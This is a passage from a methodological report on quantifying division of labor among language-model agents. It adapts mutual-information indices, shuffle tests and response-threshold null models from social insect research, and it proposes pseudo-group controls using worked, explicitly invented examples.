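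Dochkina also argues that fixed roles are a human limitation, because a language model can switch specialties without penalty. That is roughly true in her experiments, where each task was new, but not for agents that have to reread material when they change jobs. She promises to release the data, code and prompts once the paper is accepted. If the data include what each agent wrote, two coders who did not know the agents' role titles could classify the work done in each of the 160 slots of the 16-agent example. That would be enough to see whether any agent kept the same job from one task to the next.

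## Measuring division of labor with an index

The confusion table of 200 tool calls showed how well the fundraisers' titles matched their work. Division of labor can be measured without using the agents' titles, from a table that counts how many times each agent (row) did each task (column). Biologists have long summarized such tables for insect colonies, often with an index between 0 and 1 that Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues (2004) proposed in *Normalized mutual entropy in biology*.

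Suppose the three fundraisers took ten actions each.

| Agent | Posts | Emails | Page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| All agents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

### Entropy and mutual information

Altera used entropy to describe how varied a village's roles were. More generally, entropy measures uncertainty. If someone picks one of the 30 actions at random and you have to guess the task, your uncertainty is the task entropy,

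H(T) = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of all actions that went to task t. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Each task here has a third of the actions, so H(T) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, the most that three tasks allow.

Now suppose you learn that agent A took the action. A's actions are 80 percent posts, so your uncertainty falls to −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.922 bits. It falls by the same amount for B and C. The average entropy within agents, weighted by how many actions each took, is H(T|A), and the mutual information is the difference:

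I = H(T) − H(T|A) = 1.585 − 0.922 = 0.663 bits

Mutual information, which biologists often call mutual entropy, is therefore how much knowing the agent reduces your uncertainty about the task. It measures division of labor as defined here. It is symmetric, so knowing the task reduces your uncertainty about the agent by the same 0.663 bits. Gorelick and Bertram (2010), in *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices*, illustrate this with a university whose departments are segregated by sex, where you can guess a professor's sex from the department and narrow down the department from the sex.

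Dividing the mutual information by the task entropy gives 0.663 / 1.585 = 0.42, so knowing the agent removes 42 percent of the uncertainty about the task. The index is only 0.42 even though each agent spends 80 percent of its actions on one job, because entropy is sensitive to stray actions. If each agent spent 90 percent on its main job and split the rest evenly, the index would still be only 0.64. The 200-call table from the previous section has a mutual information of 0.072 bits and an index of 0.05.

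If all three agents instead split their actions (8, 1, 1), each is as concentrated as before, but all on posts. The task entropy is then 0.922 bits, the same as the entropy within each agent, so the mutual information and the index are zero. Gorelick and Bertram (2007), in *Quantifying division of labor*, reviewed fourteen indices and favored those that use the whole table of individuals and tasks, because only these capture how individuals and tasks are related.

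### Which entropy to divide by

Mutual information can be divided by the entropy of the tasks, H(T), or the entropy of the agents, H(A), which measures how evenly the agents share the actions. I / H(T) is 1 when each agent does only one task, so it answers whether agents specialize. I / H(A) is 1 when only one agent does each task, so it answers whether each task has an owner. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasps, reports both kinds of index and a total. (Its title is a reminder that division of labor need not make a group more productive.)

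Other researchers use both entropies. *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour* (Ramesh and Taborsky, 2026) divides by their geometric mean, √(H(T) × H(A)). *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues, 2026) divides by the smaller one. The choice of divisor makes a large difference when the numbers of agents and tasks differ.

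| Group | I (bits) | I / H(T) | I / H(A) | Geometric mean | Smaller entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents, three tasks, two full-time specialists per task | 1.585 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Two agents, four tasks, each agent the sole owner of two | 1.000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Reports give these versions several names and abbreviations, so it is safer to look for the divisor than to rely on the name.

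Ownership scores also fall as groups grow. In a village of 30 equally active agents and six roles, I / H(A) cannot exceed 0.53, even if every agent specializes perfectly. The village would look disorganized if its score were compared with that of a three-agent group.

Even with the same version of the index throughout, a change in the divisor can look like a change in division of labor. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure* (2023) shows that such effects can be large enough to alter scientific conclusions. Suppose a new module leaves the mutual information at 0.3 bits but narrows the range of work, so that H(T) falls from 1.5 to 0.9 bits. The index rises from 0.20 to 0.33, although knowing the agent removes as much uncertainty about the task as before. Reports should therefore give the mutual information in bits along with the index.

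The index is undefined when its divisor is zero. Ramesh and Taborsky had this problem with groups of ten cichlid fish, which could dig sand away from a shelter or defend it against an egg predator. No fish did either task in 7 of 33 trials, and 2 of the 11 groups never produced a usable value. Treating these trials as missing is reasonable for idle fish, but it would be a mistake for three agents that only wrote posts. H(T) would be zero, so I / H(T) would be undefined, even though the agents did not divide labor at all. Excluding such runs would raise the average, especially in an ablation that makes agents uniform. I / H(A) avoids this problem because it is zero for those three agents.

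### How much chance adds

Agents that choose tasks at random still produce a slightly uneven table, and the index counts that unevenness as division of labor. The reason is that entropy calculated from a small number of actions tends to be too low, as the Wilke Lab's *Information theory* page notes. With three tasks, the average error is about 0.05 bits for 30 actions and 0.14 bits for 10. H(T) comes from all 30 actions and H(T|A) from 10 per agent, so subtracting them leaves about 0.1 bit of mutual information that does not exist. For a table with R agents, C tasks and N actions, the approximate error is

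(R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here it is 4 / (60 × 0.693) = 0.096 bits, which is small compared with 0.663. But for ten agents and eight tasks, with ten actions per agent, it is about 0.45 bits, and an index of 0.15 would not be evidence of division of labor.

Very fine categories are worse because they can inflate the index. Dochkina's 16 agents used 115 different role names in at most 160 choices. If every choice had a new name, each name would belong to just one agent, and I / H(A) would be 1 even if the agents had picked the names at random.

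A shuffle test estimates the contribution of chance directly:

1. Calculate the mutual information of the real table.
2. List all the actions with their tasks, then randomly reassign the agents' names to them. Each agent keeps its number of actions, and each task keeps its total.
3. Calculate the mutual information of the shuffled table, and repeat a few thousand times.
4. Count how often a shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. That share, with 1 added to both the count and the number of shuffles, is the p-value.

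The index can also be corrected for chance using the average shuffled value, as (I − I_shuffled) / (H(T) − I_shuffled). In the worked example, this gives (0.663 − 0.096) / (1.585 − 0.096) = 0.38. *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) describes an adjusted measure by Vinh and colleagues that subtracts chance in the same way, but argues for a different correction. For small tables of agents, any reasonable correction is better than using the uncorrected index.

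A low p-value doesn't mean the division is large. In the 200-call table, chance adds about 0.014 bits, and only about one shuffle in 2,000 would reach the observed 0.072. The result is significant, but the agents' identities explain only 5 percent of the uncertainty about their tasks. A low p-value also doesn't identify the cause of the division. If only B had the email password, the p-value would also be very low. Riedl's permutation tests, covered later, are used to look for evidence of coordination by breaking the connections between agents.

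### Actions that come in runs

The ordinary shuffle treats each action as a separate choice, but an agent that starts a post may make ten tool calls before it finishes. This makes the log autocorrelated, meaning that each action resembles the one before it. If each job took about ten calls, the 200 calls represent only about 20 choices. Chance would then contribute about 0.14 bits, so the observed 0.072 would be unremarkable.

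The extreme case is an agent that does one job for the whole run. Suppose A, B and C each pick one of the three jobs at random and make 100 calls. As in the null model described earlier, at least two of them end up in different jobs 89 percent of the time, and I / H(T) is then 1. If all three pick the same job, it is undefined. Shuffling the 300 calls individually would practically never produce a score that high, so the test would give overwhelming evidence for a pattern that random choice usually produces.

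The remedy is to shuffle agent labels across whole blocks, where a block is an uninterrupted stretch of one agent working on one task. In the extreme case of only three blocks, every reassignment gives the same index, so the test correctly gives no evidence of specialization. Because blocks differ in length, agents' totals change from shuffle to shuffle, and the entropies have to be recalculated each time.

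Ramesh and Taborsky had to decide where a block ends, because their fish also worked in bouts. They plotted how likely a fish was to continue the same task as time passed. The likelihood stayed low after about 10 seconds, so they counted actions within about 10 seconds of each other as one bout. They used the bouts to study how fish followed one another, but the method works equally well for blocks. In the AI Village, the memory reset after every 40 actions is a natural boundary, although an agent often resumes the same job after it. Blocks that are too short leave some of the false evidence in place, while blocks as long as the run can remove all evidence of roles. A role that lasts for the whole run is a single choice, so showing that such choices are not random requires repeated runs.

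### Indices that use less of the table

Many reports use simpler indices. Li's specialization index is one minus normalized entropy, 1 − H(T|a) / log₂ K, where H(T|a) is the entropy of one agent's actions and K is the number of tasks. In the worked example each agent scores 0.42, but the scores would be the same if all three agents favored the same task, each splitting its actions (8, 1, 1). Li acknowledges this weakness for the case where only one kind of market condition occurs.

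Li's measure of how many prediction methods the population covers has a different weakness. It counts a method as covered if at least one learner uses it more than 30 percent of the time, so a single generalist that divides its choices evenly among three methods covers all three.

*Teams without teams* (2026), which infers team organization from activity logs, calculates the share of each actor's actions that fall in its most frequent category, then averages those shares over the group. That gives 0.8 for both versions of the fundraiser. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) calculated each agent's entropy on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The median was 0.73, and about 850 agents were close to zero because they posted in only one or two forums. The study interprets these as single-topic bots. Some may simply have posted very little, and an agent with one post always has zero entropy. The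 wasp study limited this problem by including only foragers with at least five recorded loads.

Social entropy, which Balch developed for groups of robots, applies the entropy formula to agents instead of actions. The researcher sorts the agents into groups that behave alike, and p_i is the share of agents in group i. Altera's entropy of roles is the same calculation, with GPT-4o's labels as the groups. In *When is Routing Meaningful*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) adapted social entropy to sets of language models from which a router (the software that assigns queries) chooses. They point out that three identical models and one outlier always score 0.811 bits, even if the outlier is almost the same as the rest.

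To avoid this, they use another of Balch's measures, hierarchic social entropy, which repeats the grouping at every possible similarity threshold and adds up the results. In one of their checks, three models answered three prompts, and the distance between two models was one minus the cosine similarity of their scores. The distances were 0.29 between B and C, 0.50 between A and C, and 1 between A and B. Below a threshold of 0.29, the models form three groups, with an entropy of 1.585 bits. Between 0.29 and 0.50, B and C merge, and the entropy is 0.918 bits. Above 0.50, A joins them through C, and the entropy is zero. The total is 0.29 × 1.585 + 0.21 × 0.918, or about 0.65.

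This measure reflects differences in what the models can do on test prompts, not in the work each one does. Four very different models could score high while all writing posts, and three copies of one model with the same prompt would score close to zero even if they had divided the fundraiser perfectly.

Davtyan and colleagues' measures come closest to the insect index. They trained several initially identical vision networks on an unlabeled mixture of six kinds of images, such as aerial photographs, faces and flowers. For each image, the network with the smallest error counted as the expert. Their specialization score is the mutual information between the expert and the kind of image, divided by the smaller of their two entropies. They also measure utilization, H(expert) / log K, where K is the number of networks. Utilization is 1 when the networks are experts equally often.

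The index needs to be paired with utilization. Suppose A writes 98 posts, B sends one email and C makes one page edit. Each agent does a single, different task, so every version of the index is 1, but utilization, which is calculated from each agent's share of the actions, is only 0.10. Utilization alone is not enough either, because three generalists with equal workloads have a utilization of 1 and an index of zero.

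Neither number distinguishes idleness from specialization if waiting counts as an action. In Mao and Perrault's Overcooked kitchen, a column for waiting would make the agent that waited in 72 percent of its choices look like a specialist. But leaving the column out can also be wrong, because waiting is sometimes useful. In their Commons Harvest game, about two agents harvested while the others waited, which let the apples regrow. Calculating the index both with and without waiting shows how much waiting affects it.

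*Bipartite network analysis of ant-task associations reveals task groups* also shows how much the choice of measure matters. It compared a score based on information theory with one based on how an ant's tasks linked it to different groups of workers. The scores were moderately correlated (r = −0.48, where the negative sign is expected because a low value on one means strong specialization), but they identified different ants as perfect specialists.

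### Testing whether roles last

An index calculated from one table does not show whether agents keep their roles over time. If agents rotate through the three jobs, switching every morning, the index is 1 for each morning and zero for any three consecutive mornings combined. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of bee colonies, calculated Gorelick and colleagues' index for separate days and then for all days together. Comparing the daily and combined values is a quick check on whether roles persist, though the daily values need the chance correction more because they come from fewer actions.

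Ramesh and Taborsky's study of fish shows why the check is necessary. Some groups had index values near 1, but the division of work among breeders and the three sizes of helper was mostly inconsistent over three trials at least a week apart. Average consistency was 0.18 for digging and 0.10 for defense, where 1 is perfect consistency.

*Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour* argues that one number cannot easily capture both consistency within individuals and differences between them. It reports a metric credited to Duarte and colleagues, D = q / Σp_t² − 1, where q is how often an individual repeats its previous task and Σp_t² is how often it would do so by chance. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* uses the same formula for two tasks, where D is 0 for random choices and at most 1. With three equally common tasks,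 the maximum is 2. Unlike Li's index, D is zero when everyone does the same task, but it is very sensitive to the unit of action. If an agent picks each job at random from three tasks and every job takes ten calls, it repeats its previous task in about 93 percent of calls, so D is 1.8 when calls are counted but zero when jobs are counted.

A more direct test compares the share of actions each agent spends on each task in an early window of the run and in a late one. The overlap between two sets of shares is the sum, across tasks, of the smaller of the two shares, so identical sets have an overlap of 1. Each agent's score is the overlap between its early shares and its own late shares, minus the average overlap between its early shares and the other agents' late shares.

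| What the agents do | Overlap with own late work | Overlap with others' late work | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the roles in the worked example | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| All split (8, 1, 1) in both windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swap roles in a circle between windows | 0.30 | 0.65 | −0.35 |

Shuffling the agents' names in the late window only tests the difference against chance. Three agents have six possible arrangements, so a single run cannot give a p-value below 1/6, however stable the roles are. Two runs have 36 arrangements, which lowers the minimum p-value to about 0.03. A gap between the windows prevents one long job from counting in both.

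### What studies of language-model agents have used

As of October 2026, no study of language-model agents appears to have used Gorelick and colleagues' index, though researchers have applied it to simpler simulated agents. *Social influence and interaction bias can drive emergent behavioural specialization*, for instance, calculated it after 50,000 steps in each simulation.

Studies of language models have mostly used per-agent entropies, social entropy, or measures made for one experiment, such as the lock-in score in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* and El Kandoussi's similarity between conversational profiles. *NeuroMAS* (2026) used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare each trained agent with the frozen base model. This measures how much training changed each agent, but two agents that changed in the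 same way would both score high. Riedl's method is the closest because it also uses mutual information, though to predict the group's future states rather than to match agents with tasks.

The insect index requires only a log of which agent did which task, so researchers could calculate it for many existing runs. The table lists the main options and, for each, the mistake to check for before trusting a high score.

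| Index | Question answered | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| I / H(T) | Do agents specialize? | One long job per agent, counted as many separate actions |
| I / H(A) | Does each task have an owner? | Many rare categories, such as self-chosen role names |
| I / √(H(T) × H(A)) | How closely do agents and tasks correspond overall? | A short log in which chance supplies much of the score |
| I / smaller entropy, with utilization | Do agents and tasks correspond, and do all agents carry a fair share? | An idle agent, if waiting counts as a task |
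| One minus normalized entropy, or share of the most frequent task | How concentrated is each agent's work? | All agents concentrating on the same task |
| Simple social entropy | How many kinds of agent are there, and how evenly sized? | Groups that barely differ |
| Hierarchic social entropy | How different are the agents from one another? | Agents with different abilities doing the same work |
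| D | Do agents repeat tasks more often than chance predicts? | Long jobs counted call by call |
| Early and late overlap | Does each agent keep its own mix of tasks? | One job that runs through both windows |

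## Testing against a simple rule from social insects

The shuffle test only checks whether agents and tasks are related at all, and almost any group of differing agents will pass it. If A tends to write posts and B tends to write emails, the index will exceed chance even when neither reads anything the other writes. Showing that agents divided the work among themselves requires a stricter null model, in which each agent has its own tendencies and responds to work that needs doing, but ignores the other agents.

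A simple rule to test against comes from research on social insects. Ant and bee workers divide foraging, nursing and nest building without instructions or a plan, and biologists have long looked for the simplest rule that individuals could follow to produce this pattern.

### The fixed-threshold model

Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg proposed such a rule in 1996. Each task has a stimulus of strength s, which is the visible need for it, such as the hunger signals of larvae. Each worker has a threshold θ for the task, and in each period it takes up the task with probability

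T = s² / (s² + θ²)

This is one half when s equals θ. The need grows by a fixed amount δ per period and shrinks as workers attend to it. In the form given in *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, the equation is

s(t + 1) = s(t) + δ − α n(t) / N

where n is the number of workers on the task, N is the size of the group and α measures how effective the work is.

Suppose s is 10 and two workers have thresholds of 5 and 20. Their probabilities of taking up the task are 100/125 = 0.8 and 100/500 = 0.2, so the first works four times as often as the second. This split lasts as long as the need stays near 10. At s = 10 the two probabilities add up to 1, so on average one worker is active per period, which cancels the growth in need if δ is 1 and α is 2. If the need rises, both work more and bring it down again, though neither has any information about the other.

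The ratio depends on how much work is waiting. At s = 1 it is about 15 to 1, and at s = 100 both workers are active more than 95 percent of the time. The model therefore predicts clear specialists when there is little to do and none when work piles up.

In the model, one worker can also replace another. If the need grows half as fast, it settles at about 4.5, where the first worker is active 45 percent of the time and the second 5 percent. If a researcher then removes the first worker and demand stays the same, the need climbs to about 20 and the second worker takes over the job, active half the time, without detecting that the first has left.

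### Thresholds that change with experience

The 1996 model takes the differences between workers as given. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg let the thresholds change in their 1998 paper, *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*. A worker's threshold for a task falls at a rate ξ while the worker does that task and rises at a rate φ while the worker does anything else, within limits of 1 and 1,000.

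The main example has five identical workers and two tasks. All thresholds start at 500, and every worker initially spends 10 percent of its time on each task. With ξ = 10 and φ = 1, a worker's threshold for a task falls whenever it spends more than 1/11 of its time (about 9 percent) on that task, so the workers start just above this cutoff. Small random differences in local conditions then make them diverge. Two workers ended up spending about 80 percent of their time on the second task and 5 percent on the first. The other three spent 55 percent on the first task and 5 percent on the second. These three were less active because they split the demand for their task among three workers rather than two.

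Specialization depends on how quickly workers forget. In simulations with 100 workers, where the learning and forgetting rates always added up to 11, every worker became a specialist when the forgetting rate φ was below 0.4. The number of specialists fell as φ rose from 0.4 to 2, and above 2 there were none.

This loop resembles the one in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where training also amplified an early chance difference. Here, though, a worker becomes more likely to repeat a task it has just done whether or not that helped the colony. Lasting roles among identical agents therefore don't show that the agents coordinated or that the roles were useful. In language-model agents, saved notes could have the same effect as a falling threshold, a possibility the section on memory examines.

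Theraulaz and colleagues also described a way to tell fixed from changing thresholds. In a simulated colony of 100, they removed the 50 specialists in one task and returned them later. The remaining workers started to take over the task once the absence exceeded 1,700 time units, and tended to keep it after the specialists returned if the absence had exceeded 3,700. With fixed thresholds, the old specialists resume the task however long they were away.

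### What experiments on ants found

The most useful experiment for this purpose appeared in *Nature* in 2018. Clonal raider ants have no queen, and every worker can do every job, including laying eggs. Yuko Ulrich and her colleagues at Rockefeller University put workers of the same genotype and age into colonies of 1 to 16 ants, marked each ant with paint, and tracked them with cameras. The Scientist's *Image of the day divide and conquer* gives the number of colonies as 100.

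Ulrich reports in *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* (2019) that division of labor appeared in colonies of only six ants. Ants in larger colonies were more specialized, differed more from one another, lived longer and had more offspring. Longer lives and more offspring are not by themselves evidence that specializing helped, because larger groups in the team's model had more stable conditions even without specialists, as Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social* explains.

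The researchers expected to need social interaction to explain the results. Chris Tokita and Corina Tarnita of Princeton University set out to build a model that included it, and kept the fixed-threshold model only as a baseline. The baseline reproduced the data, and without it the team might well have published an explanation based on social interactions that the data did not require.

The result still depends on some differences between the ants. Daniel Kronauer, who led the laboratory, told Gizmodo that even genetically identical ants seem to vary in their tendencies, and that the source of the variation is unknown. Copies of one base model with identical prompts have no such hidden differences, so something else must first make them differ. *Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that can do this when all agents follow one rule: the task, the agents' connections, their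 history or a random draw.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant*, that nearly identical workers also divided colony defense, and more so in larger colonies. *Group size and labour demands determine division of labour* notes that the earlier theoretical models it reviews all predict that division of labor increases with group size, although the mechanisms in real animals are largely unclear. Dochkina's higher index in larger groups, even if it did measure specialization, could therefore arise among agents that ignore one another, so the null model must have as many agents as the real group.

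A stricter experiment showed the limits of the simple model. *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021) tracked 120 colonies of 8 or 16 ants. Some colonies contained one type of ant, and others were an equal mix of two types that differed in genotype, age or body size. The team measured how widely each ant roamed as an indicator of its job, since nurses stay at the nest and foragers leave it. The model makes three predictions for mixed colonies whose two types differ only in their average thresholds.

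| Prediction of the simple model | What the ants did |
|---|---|
| Mixed colonies divide labor more than colonies of one type | True for age and body size, but not consistently for genotype |
| All colonies have the same average behavior | False: colonies of young ants, for example, stayed nearer the nest than colonies of old ones |
| The two types differ more when mixed than when apart | True for body size; mixing had no detectable effect on age groups, and it made the genotypes more alike |

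The team could qualitatively reproduce all the observed patterns, including the convergence of the genotypes, after letting the types also differ in how efficiently they worked and letting larvae differ in how much care they demanded. The convergence therefore need not be social learning, although it looks like it. In the expanded model, efficient ants work more in a mixed colony because the less efficient ones leave more undone. A fast agent that does extra work beside a slow one may likewise appear to be helping when it is only responding to a larger backlog. However, the expanded model has more adjustable parameters than the first, and Ulrich and colleagues say it can only suggest candidate mechanisms.

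### Objections to threshold models

One objection to the fixed-threshold model is that it assumes what it should explain. *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (2023) points out that the model gives individuals different thresholds from the start. That is a serious weakness in a theory of how division of labor originates. It matters less for a null model, which is meant to establish how much of a pattern follows from differences that already exist.

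A more serious problem is that researchers could choose thresholds afterwards to fit the pattern. There is independent evidence that thresholds exist. *Dynamical models of task organization in social insect colonies* (2015) cites studies in which individuals had their own sensory thresholds and this variation influenced who did which task. But Ulrich and colleagues note that researchers have rarely measured thresholds, efficiency and demand rigorously for realistic tasks. Such measurements are easier with language-model agents, because a researcher can restart the same agent from the same state hundreds of times.

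The threshold model also has alternatives. *Stochastic spatial model for the division of labor in social insects* (2016) lists six classes of model, including ones based on social inhibition, where workers discourage others from a task, and on the transfer of information between workers. Ants use pheromones to signal which task group they belong to. A good fit to the threshold model shows that communication is not needed to explain the data, but the animals may still have communicated.

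### A procedure for language-model agents

No published study appears to have used a threshold model as a null model for division of labor among language-model agents, so the following is a proposal. The need s represents the visible backlog, such as the number of unanswered donor emails. The threshold θ represents the agent's inclination toward a kind of task, which its base model, prompt and notes together determine.

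1. Choose the task categories and a measure of backlog for each, using only information that the agents could see during the run.
2. Test each agent alone, with the prompt, tools and notes it had at the start. Show it backlogs of, say, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 emails, with the option to do something else, and record how often it takes up the task. If it does so with probability p, its threshold is θ = s √((1 − p) / p). Several backlog sizes are necessary to check that the curve fits at all.
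3. Record how long the agent stays with a task and how much backlog it clears, since the ants differed in efficiency as well as in thresholds.
4. Simulate each agent working alone for a whole run and compare the result with real solo runs. If the model cannot predict one agent, it cannot serve as a null for a group.
5. Simulate the group thousands of times, with new work arriving as it did in the real run and each simulated agent reacting only to the backlogs. Calculate the index for every simulated log exactly as for the real one.
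6. Find where the real index falls among the simulated ones.

The estimates in the second step are uncertain. If an agent takes up the emails in 40 of 50 trials with a backlog of 10, its estimated threshold is 5, but the plausible range is roughly 3 to 7. The simulations should draw thresholds from that range instead of using a single value. The notes also have to be the original ones, because notes written during the group run would build the other agents' influence into the null.

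In the fundraiser example, suppose solo trials gave each agent a threshold of 5 for its favorite job and 20 for the other two, each agent has a different favorite, and each backlog stays near 10. In Ulrich and colleagues' version of the model, an idle worker considers the tasks in random order and takes the first one it accepts. If the agents choose afresh in every period, A, whose favorite job is posts, works on posts in 65 percent of periods, on emails and the page in 11 percent each, and on nothing in the remaining 13 percent.

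The index I / H(T) is then 0.32 in a very long log. In logs of 30 actions, chance raises the average to about 0.38, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The 30-action table in the previous section had an index of 0.42, which fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would match, but under this null it is an ordinary result for three agents that ignore one another. With backlogs of 40 instead of 10, the same agents would have an index of about 0.01, so a simulation with the wrong backlog could make almost any observed value look remarkable.

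If the real index is far above the simulated ones, something has strengthened the division of labor, perhaps the agents' messages or their accumulating notes. To test whether the notes are responsible, a researcher can add reinforcement to the simulation, with rates estimated from long solo runs. An index far below the simulated ones could be a sign that the agents are copying each other.

### What the rule cannot produce

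The index summarizes a whole run, and agents that coordinate could still score within the simulated range. Specific events in the log are therefore better evidence of coordination. In the null model, an agent's choice depends only on the backlogs, so an agent never leaves a preferred task because another agent has claimed it.

Suppose A has a threshold of 5 for emails and 10 emails are waiting. The model predicts that A will take them up 80 percent of the time. B then writes in the chat that it will handle the emails. If A now takes them up only 20 percent of the time while all 10 are still waiting, A has responded to B's message. The comparison must use moments before B answers any emails, because a smaller backlog would also make A take them up less often.

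A second check is how often both agents start the same task in the same period. Two agents acting independently with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would do so in 16 percent of periods. A much lower rate suggests that they avoid each other, unless the harness makes them take turns or locks a task once an agent has started it.

The takeover of a vacant job is weaker evidence of interaction than the table of causes near the beginning of this report suggests, because agents that respond only to the backlog also take over vacant jobs. When a Minecraft village loses its farmers, the food shortage alone may lead other agents to start farming. The researcher has to separate the effect of the departure from the effect of the backlog, for example by announcing that B has left while keeping the email backlog small, or by letting the backlog grow while B still appears to be active. Only a response to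 the announcement would count against the null.

### The nearest existing studies

The closest comparison between fixed rules and language models is a foraging simulation. *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 10 ants and three food patches for 1,000 steps. Fixed rules controlled all the ants in one version, a language model controlled them all in another, and each controlled half in the third. Each version ran five times. The study compared the total food collected, from which we cannot tell whether the ants divided the work.

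Other researchers have built insect mechanisms into their agents. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents bid for tasks, and a rule adjusted their recorded capabilities as they worked. After 50 rounds, 4 of the 20 agents specialized in one domain and 3 in another. The paper attributes this concentration to positive reinforcement. The 1998 model would lead us to expect such concentration from the rule itself, whatever the language model contributed. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026) describes agents that improve a shared artifact, guided by a "pressure" on each of its regions that closely resembles the stimulus.

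*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* would be a good first case for the null, because its simulated agents developed lasting roles even when they had the same skills, and did so faster when their skills were complementary. A reinforced threshold model could plausibly produce both results, since workers that start out different would specialize sooner. The paper also reports that the convergence was robust in its ablations, which is at least consistent with a cause that does not involve the social mechanisms. Dochkina's agents, however, seemed to choose new specialties for every task, while reinforcement should make agents keep the same ones. If classifying the work they actually did confirmed these changes, the reinforced version of the model would fail in that case.

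### Where the analogy fails

An ant responds to the strength of a signal, whereas a language-model agent also reads its content. Ten emails from past donors and ten complaints about the donation page create the same backlog, but agents may respond to them very differently. An agent can also read a plan and start work before any backlog exists. The null leaves out reactions to content and plans, so it may fail often. A failure shows only that the agents were not following a simple backlog rule, and the researcher still has to find out whether messages from other agents were the reason.

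Agents can influence one another even when no one has told them that there are others. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes agents that had interdependent tasks and a shared storage space, and that used each other's intermediate results without being told to collaborate. One model coordinated in 50 of 50 simulated worlds. Without the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", it did so in 1 of 50, and a second, independently built version of the experiment gave the same result. An inclination measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under a slightly different one, and a solo test is only valid if it uses the exact wording of the group run.

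Testing agents alone may also make all their thresholds look low, a problem that ants do not have. An agent trying to raise money may do every job itself because it sees that nobody else will answer the emails. Repeating the tests with an idle partner, as in the solo test described earlier, would show how much the thresholds depend on what the agent expects of others. If the two sets of thresholds differ widely, the agent has no fixed inclination to estimate, and the simulation should cover both sets.

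## Separating prompts and personas from interaction

The threshold null assumes that an agent working alone follows a backlog rule. Researchers who can rerun the agents don't need that assumption, because they can compare a group with the same agents working apart. In the fundraiser, A, B and C could take different jobs because their prompts differ, because they read one another's messages, or because those messages widen a difference that the prompts created. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it varies both the prompts and whether the agents can communicate.

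### Crossing personas with contact

The basic experiment has six versions. The agents have no persona, share the same persona, or each have a different one, and in each case they either work together or cannot see one another.

Giving every agent the same persona separates the effect of having a persona from the effect of having different ones. Comparing agents without personas to agents with different personas changes both at once. Any persona might make an agent more consistent by giving it something to refer back to. If three journalists divide the jobs as clearly as a journalist, a charity worker and a web designer do, differences between the personas don't explain the division of work.

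Hiding agents' messages from one another removes only part of their interaction. Agents that share an inbox and a donation page but have no chat can still react to each other's work, since an email that one agent has answered no longer needs an answer from another. Agents in separate copies of the environment cannot affect each other at all. Comparing these two arrangements shows the effect of shared work, and adding chat to the shared environment shows the effect of messages.

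### The pseudo-group control

Division of labor is a property of a group, so a single agent has no score to compare with the group's. The pseudo-group control solves this problem by combining agents that never interacted into groups after the fact.

1. Run each agent alone many times, with the prompt, tools and starting notes that it would have in the group.
2. Draw one solo run for each agent and put their action counts into one table, as if they had worked together.
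3. Calculate the index for this table exactly as for a real group.
4. Repeat with other draws to find the average and the spread.
5. Subtract the average from the score of the real groups.

The pseudo-groups contain every difference that arises without contact, including those due to personas, tools, chance, and any role that an agent's own notes establish during the run. Any further difference in the real groups comes from interaction. Psychologists have used the same idea with people. *Performance similarities predict collective benefits in dyadic and triadic joint visual search* simulated pairs from trials that each member had completed alone. It drew one trial from each member, took the faster response as the pair's, and repeated this 1,000 times to estimate how a pair would perform if its members acted independently.

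The numbers in this example are invented. Agents A, B and C have the personas of a journalist, a charity worker and a web designer, and each takes 100 actions.

| Agent | Alone: posts, emails, page | In the group: posts, emails, page |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 20, 20 | 80, 10, 10 |
| B | 20, 60, 20 | 10, 80, 10 |
| C | 20, 20, 60 | 10, 10, 80 |

The real group has the same proportions as the worked example for the insect index, so its mutual information is 0.663 bits. In the pseudo-group, the task entropy is 1.585 bits and the entropy within each agent is 1.371 bits, so the mutual information is 0.214 bits. Interaction therefore contributed 0.449 bits, about two thirds of the real group's total. Reporting only the real group's score would attribute all of it to interaction, including the third that came from differences the agents already had.

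Suppose the researchers then run all six versions many times and get these averages, also invented, in bits.

| Personas | Pseudo-groups | Real groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Same for all | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Different | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Different personas without contact add 0.19 bits to the lowest score, and contact without personas adds 0.10. Together they add 0.64, so 0.35 bits appear only when both are present and can't be assigned to either cause alone. For example, B's persona may give it a slight preference for emails, and A and C may leave the emails alone once they read that B has started on them.

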